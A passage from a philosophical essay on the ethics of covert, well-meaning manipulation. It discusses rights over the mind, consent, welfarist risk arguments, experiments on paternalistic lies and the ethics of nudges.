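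How big an interference is may depend on how important the affected mental states are. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a post on the blog The Page 99 Test, Douglas gives the example of his belief that the scientific method is reliable, which is important because much of his other thinking depends on it. An attachment to a friend who died long ago may be important simply because you regard it as important. Douglas doesn't know whether knock-on effects also make an interference bigger, as when someone slips a mood-lifting drug into your coffee and you develop a passion for model trains as your gloom fades.

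The man with the mole might ask the same question about his wife's film. He would have felt the same dread whatever the state of his mole. One gloomy evening may be too slight a change to infringe his right, but the gloom also led him to see a doctor. The brother who took the taxi has a weaker case under this right, because he believed what his sister told him, as people normally do. His stronger complaint is that she lied. Douglas places deception in a large grey area between interference and mere influence.

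### Nudges and thirst

Nudges are difficult for this account because many of them rely on habits of choice that involve little thought. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt defends nudges by arguing that such habits can be rational. On his view, a way of deciding is rational if it reliably gets people what they want in the surroundings where they use it.

In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas tests this defence with the example of a prison cafeteria. The staff put the healthiest food at eye level and tell the prisoners why, but the prisoners have nowhere else to eat. Most of them presumably want to stay healthy, so their habit of taking whatever they notice first now serves them better. By Schmidt's standard, the nudge makes them more rational. In a second case, the prisoners also drink too little, so the staff spray a hormone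 into the air that makes them thirsty. Thirst usually leads people to drink what they need, so the same defence seems to cover the spray.

The philosopher Neil Levy argues that nudges typically give people reasons. Douglas thinks that the most plausible version of this defence would also justify giving some drugs without consent. If that seems unacceptable, the defences justify too much. The argument shows that a nudge needs a better defence than the fact that it helps people get what they want. It doesn't show that moving food to eye level infringes anyone's right, since the effect on a prisoner's mind may be too small.

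### A right to respond to reasons

*The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) instead proposes a right to form attitudes in light of reasons. On this proposal, the only fully permissible ways to try to influence someone's thinking are those that try to engage her rational faculties. Secret brain surgery and subliminal messages infringe this right, and so do advertisements and nudges that give no reasons.

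This explains why a good argument doesn't infringe the right, however much it changes someone's mind. But the right seems too broad. The host who asks his shy guest about her garden wants to relax her, not to convince her of anything, and this seems fully permissible. In *Manipulation, and Mental Integrity*, Aas (2026) also argues for a distinct right over the mind, but holds that people don't infringe it if consent or a morally authoritative social convention authorises what they do. Such a convention authorises putting guests at ease, but none authorises persuading them to resign from their jobs by playing on their insecurities.

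The right to respond to reasons also poorly explains how influencing Lucien's dreams could wrong him, because he isn't forming attitudes in light of reasons while he dreams about clouds. People who are sure that you wronged him will prefer Douglas's right, while those who doubt it may count this as a point in favour of the right to respond to reasons.

Neither right clearly covers Vera. Her eyes go to the top of the page whether or not the story there deserves her attention. But she draws her conclusions from the evidence in the article, and different evidence would lead her to different conclusions. On Douglas's account, the effect on her attention on any one morning is probably too small to count. After several months she weighs evidence differently, which is important by his standard because so many of her other beliefs depend on how she weighs it. But that change came about mostly through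 her own reading and thinking. Whether her son infringed her right may therefore depend on whether knock-on effects count, a question Douglas left open when discussing the model trains.

Some philosophers think that the diaries and phones people rely on are literally parts of their minds. If they are right, Douglas would accept that rearranging the books someone often consults could infringe the right, though he also offers a narrower version of the right that excludes such objects. Vera could use this argument against her son, but it would not be very convincing, because she reads the page to find out what is happening in the world, whereas a diary holds its owner's thoughts.

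On the rival proposal, whether Vera's right is infringed depends on whether we look at her beliefs or her son's method. She now forms her beliefs in light of better reasons, which is what the right is supposed to protect. But her son's method is to choose the order of the stories, and that order gives her no reason to believe any of them. If that is enough to infringe her right, every newspaper editor infringes readers' rights, because every editor has to put some story first. Unlike Vera, though, newspaper readers know that an editor has chosen the order, and they can buy another paper. Vera's strongest objection is that she didn't know about her son's choice and so couldn't refuse it, but secrecy of this kind wrongs her only if she was entitled to refuse.

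### Gibert's Reductive View

Sophie Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, denies that there is anything distinctively wrong with manipulating people. She says most philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it impairs, bypasses or non-rationally influences people's reasoning about what to do. On her own Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference.

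Her evidence consists of cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse and yet seems to do nothing wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply to Gibert, sets out several of them:

- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the prices make him willing to pay more for sweaters and ties.
- A lawyer picks an expert witness who is charming and a family man, to win over the jury.
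- A negotiator plays on the other side's ego.
- A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, and he starts taking foolish risks.

Gibert thinks that none of these people does anything even pro tanto wrong.

Parmer replies that people who think about law, bargaining and sport very much disagree about whether such tactics are moral, so Gibert can't simply rely on her own reaction to them. And even if the tactics are permissible, manipulation may still be wrong by default, meaning wrong unless something outweighs or removes the objection. Parmer thinks the conventions of competition can remove the objection because they serve goods that everyone involved shares, including knowledge and enjoyment. Gibert rejects this appeal to conventions.

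In another of Gibert's cases, a police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. She points out that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology. Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, although locking people up is normally a serious wrong. By taking hostages, he forfeited his claims against being manipulated and being locked up.

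Parmer's answers are good, but they don't establish that helpful manipulation is wrong, only how it could be wrong by default even though taunting an opponent is fine. Tonya wasn't competing with Irving and had done nothing to forfeit her rights, so neither exemption applies to her. But Gibert disputes that manipulating her was objectionable in the first place.

According to Parmer, if manipulation as such is never what is wrong, Gibert must also explain why people so often complain of it. One of Gibert's cases shows how hard this is. Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that he has no chance with Sue. Gibert says this wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people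 have, and it is odd to include a right against being misled while denying one against being manipulated.

This gap matters a great deal for helpful manipulation, because the Reductive View's implications depend on which rights people have. The sister's lie infringes a right on almost any list of rights. Irving told no lies, but if he kept Tonya's attention on real dangers until she overestimated them, he misled her much as Molly misled Tom. If she judged the dangers correctly and he only made her feel them more strongly, he didn't mislead her, and on a short list of rights he didn't wrong her.

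The wife who chose the sad film told no lie, broke no promise and took nothing from her husband. He could object only if he had a right to know why she chose it, and people don't generally owe each other an explanation of their motives. A short list of rights wouldn't forbid what Vera's son did either. She might say that the page was hers, like the kitchen that the man's mother-in-law rearranged, and that her son needed her permission to change it. That complaint is reasonable, but she could make it even if he had only changed the colour of the headlines, so it isn't about his influence on her mind.

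So the Reductive View, combined with a short list of rights, implies that much helpful manipulation wrongs nobody. But Gibert could add Douglas's right to her list, since it is a right against interference, not against manipulation as such. The wife's film would then wrong her husband if its effect on him was significant enough. Renzo wouldn't need to settle which other rights people have, because he objects to the way a manipulator takes over someone's capacity to act on reasons.

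### Agreeing in advance

People can usually waive their rights. This requires actual agreement, not just the possibility of agreement that some Kantians look for. Douglas gives the example of a man who agrees, while fully competent, that his doctor may pin him down and inject him with a calming drug if he becomes delirious. If the doctor later does so, this probably doesn't infringe the man's right, because the man has waived it. Douglas assumes that the right over the mind can be waived the same way.

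Volunteers in placebo trials come close to agreeing to an influence they won't notice. They agree to take pills without knowing whether they are getting the real drug or a dummy. Some of those on the dummy may feel better partly because they expect to, without being able to tell at the time that this is the reason. But the researchers have told them beforehand that they might get a dummy and why, and they can leave the trial whenever they like, so they can't fairly complain later that nobody told them which pill they were taking. If a doctor instead gives his patient sugar pills and calls them a new painkiller, the patient hasn't agreed to be tricked into feeling better, because he agreed only to take a painkiller.

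Medicine hidden in food can fall on either side of this line. Suppose Arthur, who lives in a care home, refuses an antidepressant, knowing what it is for. A nurse hides it in his porridge, and his mood improves. Like the barista, she has interfered with someone's body and mind without consent, and Arthur had also explicitly refused.

Suppose that years earlier, when he first learned he had dementia, Arthur asked the staff to hide his medicine if he ever became too confused to understand why he needed it. If he is now that confused, the nurse is doing what he authorised. If he still understands and has changed his mind, his refusal today cancels his earlier request. If he is too confused to decide and never expressed a view, somebody else has to decide for him. The nurse may then have good reasons to hide the medicine, but she can't claim that he agreed to it.

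A waiver covers only what the person had in mind when she gave it. If Tonya told Irving to do whatever it took to stop her going back, she probably gave him permission to frighten her, but not to forge a letter from her sister. The waiver also has to be free of manipulation, so a husband who manipulates his wife into letting him manage her moods doesn't have her valid permission.

An influence is harder to withdraw from when you don't notice it. Once the delirious man recovers and learns what happened, he can tell his doctor never to do it again. If Vera had agreed in January to let her son reorder her news without telling her when, she might have forgotten about it by June. The reordering might also have changed what she thought of the arrangement. An end date or an occasional reminder would help, and would do little to weaken the reordering, which doesn't need secrecy to work.

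### When infringing the right is justified

When Douglas says that you have a right against some treatment, he means that others owe you a pro tanto duty not to treat you that way. Stronger reasons can therefore justify infringing the right. Dore-Horgan and Douglas, in *Thinking What We Want*, distinguish these reasons from limits on what a right covers. A competent volunteer in a placebo trial has no complaint because he has waived the relevant part of the right, and a hostage taker has none because he has forfeited it. The drunk brother may have forfeited it too, since he was about to endanger others. Tonya had neither waived nor forfeited anything, so if she had such a right and Irving infringed it, he needed a justification.

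The legal right to freedom of thought is usually considered absolute, so nothing can justify infringing it. *Enslaving Minds* (2025) points out that this fits badly with the common view that manipulation is sometimes justified. If Tonya had an absolute right against what Irving did, he should have let her go back to her partner.

Irving's justification is strong if she was in serious danger and he had already tried talking to her honestly. Vera's son has almost none, because he could have told her about the order of the stories and achieved nearly as much. The wife's case depends on whether she could have got her husband to a doctor by telling him plainly that moles like his can be cancer.

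Someone who justifiably infringes a right usually still owes the right-holder something. If you break your neighbour's window to put out a fire in her kitchen, you did the right thing, but you should tell her what happened and perhaps help pay for the glass. Irving has no damage to pay for, because Tonya is better off, so what he owes her may seem too trivial to matter. Fornaroli (2025), in *The Moral Magic Problem in Theories of Rights*, describes a general puzzle of this kind. If rights protect interests, and breaching a right always wrongs its holder, then people can apparently wrong each other by frustrating interests that hardly matter.

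But Tonya's interest in knowing what Irving did isn't trivial. She may still be more afraid than she has reason to be, and she may turn to him again the next time she faces a hard decision. If he tells her once she is safe, she can reconsider the fear, decide how far to trust him and ask him not to do it again. He can also apologise without saying he should have acted differently, by admitting that the decision was hers and that he interfered with it. Parmer's explanation of why nobody apologises to the hostage taker doesn't apply to Tonya, because she forfeited nothing. If we decided on reflection that Irving owed her neither an explanation nor an apology, that would be good evidence that he hadn't infringed any of her rights.

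Disclosure is harder when it would undo the benefit. If Amélie tells the widow that she made up the husband's wish to come back, the widow loses the comfort Amélie gave her and learns that Amélie deceived her about her marriage. If Amélie says nothing, the widow goes on believing the lie and never has the chance to object.

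## The view that hidden influence is only risky

Irving should probably tell Tonya what he did, because she may still be too frightened and may trust him too readily next time. Both reasons concern dangers, and on the risk view there are no other kinds of reason. Hidden influence may also insult people or take decisions away from them, but on this view that matters only because people tend to end up worse off when their helpers behave like this.

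### Who knows best

Sunstein gives welfarists a reason to condemn manipulation that doesn't depend on Kant. Manipulators replace the choices of the people whose lives are affected with those of outsiders, who are likely to lack important information. The man with the mole, for example, may know that a doctor looked at it last month and found nothing wrong. If his wife had asked him to make an appointment, he could have told her so. Sunstein makes the same complaint about lies and paternalistic coercion.

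*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek. They were mainly worried about coercion, but their belief that people generally know their own interests best is also a reason for others to only inform and persuade them. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, the odds are that it interferes wrongly. An argument about odds allows for exceptions, so it gives us no reason to object to an outsider who really does know better.

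Sunstein adds an argument about motives. He counts influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Someone with good reasons could simply offer them, so if he plays on people's feelings instead, we may suspect that he is serving himself. That suspicion is fair when a bank advertises an expensive credit card with pictures of happy, elegant shoppers, but less fair to Irving if he turned to fear only after honest talk had failed.

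Both arguments are about what manipulators are usually like, so they allow for exceptions, as Sunstein accepts. He says that for a welfarist, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb. It generally works well, but it can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is informed and genuinely interested in the other person's welfare. For example, a smoker who desperately wants to quit might benefit a great deal from being manipulated.

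Sunstein describes a hard case from his own family in *Defining Manipulation*. After hospital tests, his mother told his father that the doctors had found nothing serious. In fact he had a brain tumour and about a year to live. Sunstein says he doesn't know whether she was wrong to lie. She presumably knew her husband better than any outsider, but she still had to guess how he would have spent the year if he had known it was his last. A welfarist would want to know whether she guessed correctly and how the lie affected everyone else. If the lie was best for all of them, a welfarist would have no objection to it.

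### Five dangers

The most obvious danger is that the manipulator makes a mistake. The wife may not know that her husband was once seriously depressed, and her sad film could make him ill again.

Another danger is self-interest, which helpers don't always notice in themselves. Vera's son might start to favour articles that agree with his own politics, sincerely believing they are the careful ones. Even if he never does, he could whenever he liked. Some philosophers call this kind of power over a person domination, and they object to it whether or not anyone uses it.

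Secrecy also deprives helpers of feedback. If Vera knew that her son was choosing the order of her news stories, she could tell him that he keeps putting the local news she needs too low. Since she doesn't know, he can repeat the mistake for years, and if he ordered the news for a whole country, the mistake would affect everyone.

People's judgement may weaken if they don't use it. Sunstein points out that even people who don't know best can learn from their errors. The wife whose husband managed her moods for ten years made few errors to learn from.

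Finally, people who discover hidden influence may stop trusting the person behind it. The evidence on helpful lies is mixed. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, found that people were more willing to hand money to someone who had told a helpful lie than to someone who had told a harmful truth. But Lupoli's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*, reports that they also found such lies damaged trust in the liar's integrity. Someone may reasonably trust a kind liar with her money and still doubt what he tells her about her health.

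None of these dangers remains if the helper knows everything relevant and cares only about the person he is helping. He doesn't favour himself, and he makes no mistakes that feedback would need to correct. He also knows whether his help will weaken her judgement and whether she will find out and feel betrayed. Either could still harm her, but he has taken that into account and goes ahead only if she will be better off overall.

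A book review published by the Independent Institute attributes two objections to Mark White, a critic of libertarian paternalism. The first is that planners may be unable to work out what people's interests are. The second is that, even if they could, they might have no right to use their power to change people's choices. On the risk view, a planner who had fully answered the first objection and could be relied on to mean well would face no further objection.

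Jonathan Baron, another welfarist, says in *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation* (2016) that manipulation is bad because it is meant to prevent good reflection or the choice such reflection would lead to. By good reflection he means open-minded thinking that serves a person's own goals. Vera's son encourages this kind of thinking. Irving may have discouraged it by feeding Tonya's fear, but he also brought her to the choice she had made when she was thinking well. If reflection is valuable because it serves people's goals, it is hard to see what she lost by reaching the same goal without it.

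### How reliable a secret helper has to be

Real helpers are sometimes wrong, so we need to ask how often they can be wrong before secrecy does more harm than good. In an invented example, Leah has firm views about where her friends should put their savings, and she is wrong with probability p. A friend who does what Leah wants gains 1 if she is right and loses 10 if she is wrong.

If Leah steers her friends covertly, they all do what she wants and nobody notices her errors. Each friend gets (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p on average.

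If she advises them openly, 30 per cent refuse and gain nothing. The other 70 per cent follow her advice, but they know whose idea it was and watch the results, so they undo 80 per cent of her errors. Each remaining error causes a loss of 10, so the average loss per error is 2. Open advice is therefore worth 0.7 × (1 − p − 2p), or 0.7 − 2.1p.

| How often Leah is wrong | Covert influence | Open advice |
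|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 per cent | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 3.4 per cent | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 5 per cent | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 10 per cent | −0.10 | 0.49 |

Covert influence is better than open advice only if Leah is wrong less than about 3.4 per cent of the time. If she is wrong more than about 9 per cent of the time, her friends would be better off if she left them alone. Her open advice, however, is worth having unless she is wrong at least a third of the time.

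The threshold depends heavily on how much harm an error does. If an error did only 1 unit of harm, covert influence would be better until Leah was wrong about 26 per cent of the time. The host who seats his shy guest beside somebody easygoing may be closer to this case. If lost trust and weakened judgement took another 0.1 off the value of covert influence, the original threshold would fall to about 2.2 per cent. The example also assumes that Leah's friends refuse good advice as often as bad. If they refuse bad advice more often than good, she has even more reason to be open.

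Leah also has little chance of finding out how reliable she is, because nobody tells her about her errors. If she thinks she is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the true figure is 5 per cent, she will believe that secrecy makes each friend about 0.21 better off when it makes them about 0.15 worse off.

But if Leah is never wrong, secrecy comes out ahead by 0.3, and all of that advantage comes from the friends who would have refused her advice. Those friends seem to have the clearest complaint against her, yet a welfarist has to say that she should steer them anyway and that they have nothing to complain about.

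A welfarist could resist this by counting disrespect as a harm. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to his critics, Sunstein (2016) says that dignity might be a component of welfare or an independent value. If it is a component, even an infallible Leah makes her friends lose some welfare, and if each loses more than 0.3, she should always be open. But like the argument that autonomy is part of a good life, this allows a large enough benefit to make up for the loss. If dignity is an independent value, welfare isn't all that matters, and the risk view is incomplete.

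### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

People like Leah can't tell how reliable they are, so welfarists may want a rule that doesn't let manipulators decide whether they are exceptions. In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein (2022) argues that welfarists and Kantians should both endorse a moral right not to be manipulated. He adds that the prohibition should bind officials and regulators as well as private institutions.

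He is more cautious about the law. A legal right against manipulation could easily be too vague or too broad, and the law doesn't forbid lies as such, or even cruelty. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) recommends starting with a ban on the most egregious practices, on the grounds that some manipulators are thieves. A Guardian article that argues for the same pair of rights describes the worst cases as those in which people don't realise that they are committing themselves to certain terms, and wouldn't agree to the terms if they knew them.

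Such a law would not apply to Irving, because he didn't take anything from Tonya or sign her up for anything. Sunstein counts hidden influence among the worse kinds of manipulation, but he thinks the ethical objection is stronger when the manipulator's goals are self-interested or venal, and Irving's goals were neither.

The moral right might still protect Tonya, but a welfarist can give it only limited support in her case. A driver who runs a red light at three in the morning, when she can see for a mile in every direction that nobody is coming, breaks a good rule. The rule is good partly because drivers who think the road is clear are sometimes wrong. But if she is right, she has put nobody in danger and nobody in particular has a complaint. If the rule against manipulation is like this and Irving knew he was right, he broke a useful rule without wronging Tonya.

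### Is the sense of wrong a habit?

Many people feel that Tonya has a complaint even when they imagine an Irving who can't go wrong. Defenders of the risk view can try to explain this feeling away by saying that we learned to resent manipulation from dealing with ordinary manipulators, who are often selfish or mistaken, and that the resentment has become automatic. Similarly, a visitor may tremble on a tower's glass floor although she knows it will hold her. Her fear is useful on cliffs, but it isn't evidence that the floor is dangerous.

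The history of the word gives this some support. In *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, a comment on Sunstein's paper, Posner quotes a definition of manipulation as playing on someone by unfair or insidious means "especially to one's own advantage". He argues that common law courts and government regulators have always treated it as an indirect form of fraud. If we formed our idea of manipulation around swindlers, we might well resent it even from people who aren't trying to cheat us.

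Opponents of the risk view reply that we still resent hidden influence when the risks are removed, as we would expect if our resentment were a response to something else. This alone doesn't settle much, because people also feel fear on a glass floor they know is safe. We need to know whether our resentment varies with the danger when other things change.

Consent often doesn't make a hidden influence less risky. A woman whose alarm clock is set ten minutes fast is just as likely to hurry out without her keys whether she or her husband set it, yet she may have a complaint only if he did. A defender of the risk view can answer that her agreement to the trick is good evidence that it suits her. But a surgeon who operates on a woman after she has refused isn't excused even if he knows for certain that she will be better off. She knows what she is refusing, and most people would say that he wrongs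 her.

The debunking argument could also explain away the judgement that the surgeon wronged his patient by ignoring a refusal, since surgeons who do this are usually dangerous. It could explain away the householder's complaint about the harmless nap in the same way, since most intruders are dangerous. A consistent welfarist may accept both explanations. But then the argument isn't specifically about manipulation, and anyone who is sure that the surgeon wronged his patient has a reason to doubt it.

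People also resent manipulators who gain nothing. *Defining Manipulation* retells one of the philosopher John Rawls's wartime memories. A Lutheran pastor told Rawls's unit that God aimed their bullets at the Japanese and protected them from Japanese bullets. Rawls was furious, though he wrote that he didn't know why. He scolded the pastor for saying things he assumed the pastor knew were false, and he thought Christian doctrine shouldn't be used to comfort the troops. The sermon might have made some of the soldiers reckless, but Sunstein thinks Rawls was angry because the pastor was treating them with contempt.

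### Experiments on paternalistic lies

Psychologists have tested how people react when they learn that someone has lied to them for their own good. In *Paternalistic lies*, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) ran seven experiments with 2,260 participants. They call a lie paternalistic if the liar means to help but must assume what is best for the other person. They compared these lies with lies that indisputably helped the person deceived.

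Most of the experiments used a game in which participants believed they were playing with another person, the sender, although a computer played that part. The sender saw the result of a coin toss and told the participant whether it was heads or tails. In the early versions, the participant then chose heads or tails, and whether the choice was correct determined which of two prizes was on offer. Only the sender knew what the prizes were, and the sender gained nothing from either. By lying about the coin, the sender could steer the participant towards the other prize. Afterwards the participants learned everything, including whether the sender had lied.

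In one experiment with 534 people, the paternalistic lie switched which prize they had a chance of winning, $10 that day or $30 in three months. Earlier tests had suggested that people found these chances about equally attractive. Participants rated the sender's moral character from 1 to 7, giving honest senders an average of 5.40 and liars 3.67. When the lie got people two lottery tickets rather than one, liars averaged 4.70 and honest senders 4.50, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

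Lupoli and his colleagues found that participants rated paternalistic liars poorly for three reasons. Participants doubted that the liar was trying to do what was best for them, thought the liar had misjudged what they wanted, and felt that the liar had violated their autonomy. Doubts about the liar's motives and judgement concern risk. The complaint about autonomy doesn't seem to, but participants didn't make it when the lie won them an extra ticket. This is a difficulty for the view that a lie violates people's autonomy however much they gain from it.

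Another experiment supports the opposing view. The researchers asked people before the game which prize they would prefer, and analysed the results for 223 of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, satisfaction with the prize averaged 5.49 after an honest message and 4.65 after a lie. Lying reduced satisfaction by about as much among people who got the prize they preferred as among those who didn't, so a good result didn't remove the objection. A defender of the risk view can reply that the sender didn't know which prize the other person wanted and had only been lucky.

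Reassurance about the sender's motives had a limited effect. In a game with 528 people, some received a note from the sender that read, "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." Participants could then take away part or all of a $10 bonus that the sender might win. On average, they took $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from honest senders. The note did not significantly change these amounts, but it did improve participants' opinion of the sender's character.

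In the last experiment, 206 people imagined that a doctor, a financial adviser or a government official had lied to them, and half were told as a fact that the liar sincerely meant well. This raised ratings of the liar's character from 3.53 to 3.76 but had no significant effect on how far people felt that the liar had violated their autonomy. The complaint about autonomy therefore doesn't seem to be just suspicion about motives, though it may still reflect a fear of error, because the liars in these stories didn't know what people wanted.

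Even people who read that the liar meant well only moderately agreed that he was trying to do what was best for them, averaging 4.68 out of 7, compared with 4.18 for those who read nothing about his motives. If people find it this hard to accept a stated good motive, they may also find it hard to imagine an Irving who can't go wrong, which helps the debunking argument.

None of the experiments tested the case that divides the two sides most sharply, a lie that is certain to benefit someone who would have refused the benefit, as some of Leah's friends would have. Almost anyone would choose two lottery tickets over one, so a sender who lied to provide the second ticket was doing what participants would have wanted. Another limitation is that participants rated the liar's character or their own feelings, and a person can think well of Irving while believing that he owes Tonya an explanation.

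### Gambling with someone else's life

Defenders of the risk view can accept that Tonya has a complaint even though things turned out well. Suppose a friend who has been drinking heavily hides it from you and drives you home safely. When you find out the next day, you can reasonably be angry with him. You are unharmed, but he risked your life without asking you. It seems that he wronged you by imposing that risk, and that he would have done so even if you had never found out.

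Not every risk wrongs the person who bears it. Even a sober driver exposes you to some danger, but you accepted the ordinary dangers of driving when you got into the car. You didn't accept the extra danger of a drunk driver, and your friend made sure you couldn't refuse it. Irving's tactic might likewise have left Tonya afraid of people in general, or too ashamed to ask for help, and because he hid it, she had no say in whether to run those risks. This gives the risk view a way to explain why he might owe her an explanation even though his tactic worked.

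However, your friend made your journey more dangerous, while Irving probably made Tonya's life much safer. If a complaint about risk depends on how much danger someone adds overall, Tonya has no such complaint against Irving. A defender of the risk view could reply that Irving wronged her by choosing which risks she would run. But even if his tactic carried no risk at all, he would still be choosing for her between going back and staying away, so this complaint would remain.

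## What the debate over nudges shows

Governments, hospitals and employers steer people for their own good, sometimes without telling them. Nudges are a well-studied way of doing this. Philosophers have argued about what makes a nudge acceptable, and psychologists have tested whether nudges still work on people who know about them.

In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein describes three camps that formed in response to research on how irrational people can be. Coercive paternalists think the research strengthens the case for mandates and bans, while antipaternalists think it justifies much less. Libertarian paternalists want to use it to help people without restricting them, for instance through warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment.

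### The safeguards

Suppose a firm enrols all its new employees in a pension scheme and lets them leave by ticking a box. For Thaler and Sunstein, this counts as a nudge only if leaving is easy and cheap. Requiring employees to see a lawyer first would make the scheme more forceful than a nudge. The scheme should also make employees better off "as judged by themselves", so the firm has to go by what employees want rather than what their managers think they should want. For governments, Thaler and Sunstein add a publicity principle, which rules out any policy that officials would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to citizens.

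De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, question whether people need to know about a nudge to resist it easily. A simple example supports them. A man who loves chocolate cake will walk past the fruit at the front of the counter whether or not he knows why it is there. If he doesn't know, however, he can't object to the nudge or ask the manager to stop.

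The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch think that keeping people's options open is not enough. Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* quotes their suggestion that shaping people's choices may threaten liberty more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has at least chosen to do so, unlike someone who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. Hausman and Welch worry that such influence threatens people's control over their own deliberation and is open to abuse. Defenders of the risk view share the worry about abuse.

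### Defaults, frames and labels

The pension scheme relies on a default, which is what happens to people who do nothing. Some employees stay in because they keep meaning to read about the scheme but never do. Others assume the firm chose the default because it suits most people, so they treat it as advice.

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, discusses a different pension nudge, Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree well in advance to put their next pay rise into their pensions. They agree more readily than they would once they had the money, partly because people dislike giving up what they already have and partly because it is easier to be strong-willed about the future.

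Framing works differently. When the surgeon cites a 90 per cent survival rate, his patient still has to decide whether to have the operation, and she has a relevant fact to go on. She could work out that one patient in ten dies, but the survival rate sounds more reassuring.

Shoppers can learn a soup's salt content from its label, and they can ignore it if they don't care about salt. But somebody chose what to print on the label, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that nutrition labels may lead people to choose food for their health when they would otherwise have chosen it for its taste.

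Disclosing these influences would therefore help people to different degrees. Shoppers can already see what the label is for. A patient who learns about framing can work out the other figure by subtraction and consider both. But an employee who learns about the default still has to fill in the form to opt out, and she may keep putting it off.

### Is some influence unavoidable?

Defenders of nudges often point out that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level and a surgeon has to mention one of the two figures first. If the arrangement will influence people anyway, choosing one that helps them seems harmless.

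The encyclopedia entry answers with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. Another passenger is a rival for the same job. Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, to make him late. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into some people, but that does not excuse deliberately bumping his rival off the train.

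Jones meant to harm his rival, so we can't learn much from the example about helpful influence. Suppose instead that the other passenger is a friend, and Jones bumps him off the train because he knows the job would make his friend miserable. The friend can still object, and the crowding is no better an excuse than it was with the rival.

Hansen and Jespersen, who proposed a framework for classifying nudges, also deny that nudges are acceptable just because influence is unavoidable. They argue that policymakers take on responsibilities when they deliberately intervene in people's lives. A manager who puts salad at eye level to change what people eat has to answer for the effect in a way that she wouldn't if the salad had ended up there by chance.

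A more careful version of the defence holds that a nudge merely replaces one influence with another of the same kind. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. All the ways in which a nudge influences people's choices are of kinds that would have influenced those choices anyway.
2. An intervention doesn't wrong people if this is true of it.
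3. So the nudge doesn't wrong them.

Any two influences differ in many small ways that don't matter morally, such as whether Jack or Jill stocked the shelf. Douglas therefore counts a new influence as different in kind only if it is more morally problematic than the one it replaces.

Even ordinary nudges may fail this test. Without the manager's plan, crisps might have ended up at eye level because that made restocking quicker. Now someone has put salad there to change what customers buy. Hausman and Welch think such deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another, even if people would have chosen just as badly without it. The direction of the influence has also changed, because the arrangement used to favour customers who prefer crisps and now works against them. Defenders of nudges have to say that these differences usually don't matter, or their defence will cover hardly any nudges.

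Douglas then tests the defence with another spray, similar to the thirst hormone in his prison cafeteria. The staff of a university cafeteria spray a safe drug that gives customers a mild desire for flavours that vegetables usually have. This seems to wrong the customers, but the staff can defend it in the same way. Our choices always depend partly on the chemistry of our bodies and surroundings. Hunger, for example, affects what we buy. The staff have only replaced some accidental chemical influences with deliberate ones that favour different choices. If those changes don't make it wrong for the manager to move the salad, it is hard to see why they would make it wrong to use the spray.

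One reply is that a drug would be stronger than the influences it replaces, or would feel different. Douglas answers that we can imagine a drug without these differences, and that ordinary nudges can also be slightly stronger than what they replace. A better reply is that the spray interferes with people's bodies without their consent. Douglas agrees that this may separate the two cases, but he thinks the right over one's body rests on deeper rights over one's person, and critics say that nudges infringe those as well. Defenders of nudges would have to explain why interfering with the body infringes these deeper rights when deliberately influencing someone's motives doesn't.

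They could also accept that the spray wrongs nobody, concede that some nudges wrong people, or simply insist that the cases differ. Douglas thinks each answer has a drawback. The philosopher Viktor Ivanković is more hopeful about separating nudges from drugs. He considers physical invasiveness, how easily people can be told about an influence and avoid it, and whether some influence of that sort was inevitable. None of these may be enough by itself, but he argues that together they are.

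Whether or not Ivanković is right, the fact that some influence was inevitable doesn't show that deliberate influence wrongs nobody. At most, it shows that people can't complain merely because something other than a reason affected their choice, which was not Vera's complaint.

### Preferences that a nudge creates

It can be hard to tell whether a nudge makes people better off as judged by themselves. Suppose a hospital asks 100 people whether they would want a feeding tube if they were dying, and none of them has ever thought about it. If the form has "yes" already ticked, 70 of them leave it, and a year later they say they are happy with their choice. The same happens if "no" is already ticked. The hospital can't choose between the defaults by asking people afterwards, because the default helped to produce their approval.

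Libertarian paternalists want to help people get what they already prefer, but Kniess (2021) points out in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* that people's surroundings also affect which preferences they form. The more an influence shapes someone's outlook, the weaker her later approval is as evidence that it was good for her.

An obvious solution is to go by what people wanted before the nudge. This works well when they had a clear aim but were failing to pursue it. Bovens writes that this can happen because people don't know how to reach their goal, forget to act, or give in to temptation. They may also be willing to donate their organs after death but too queasy to think about it. A nudge can then bring their choices into line with what they already want.

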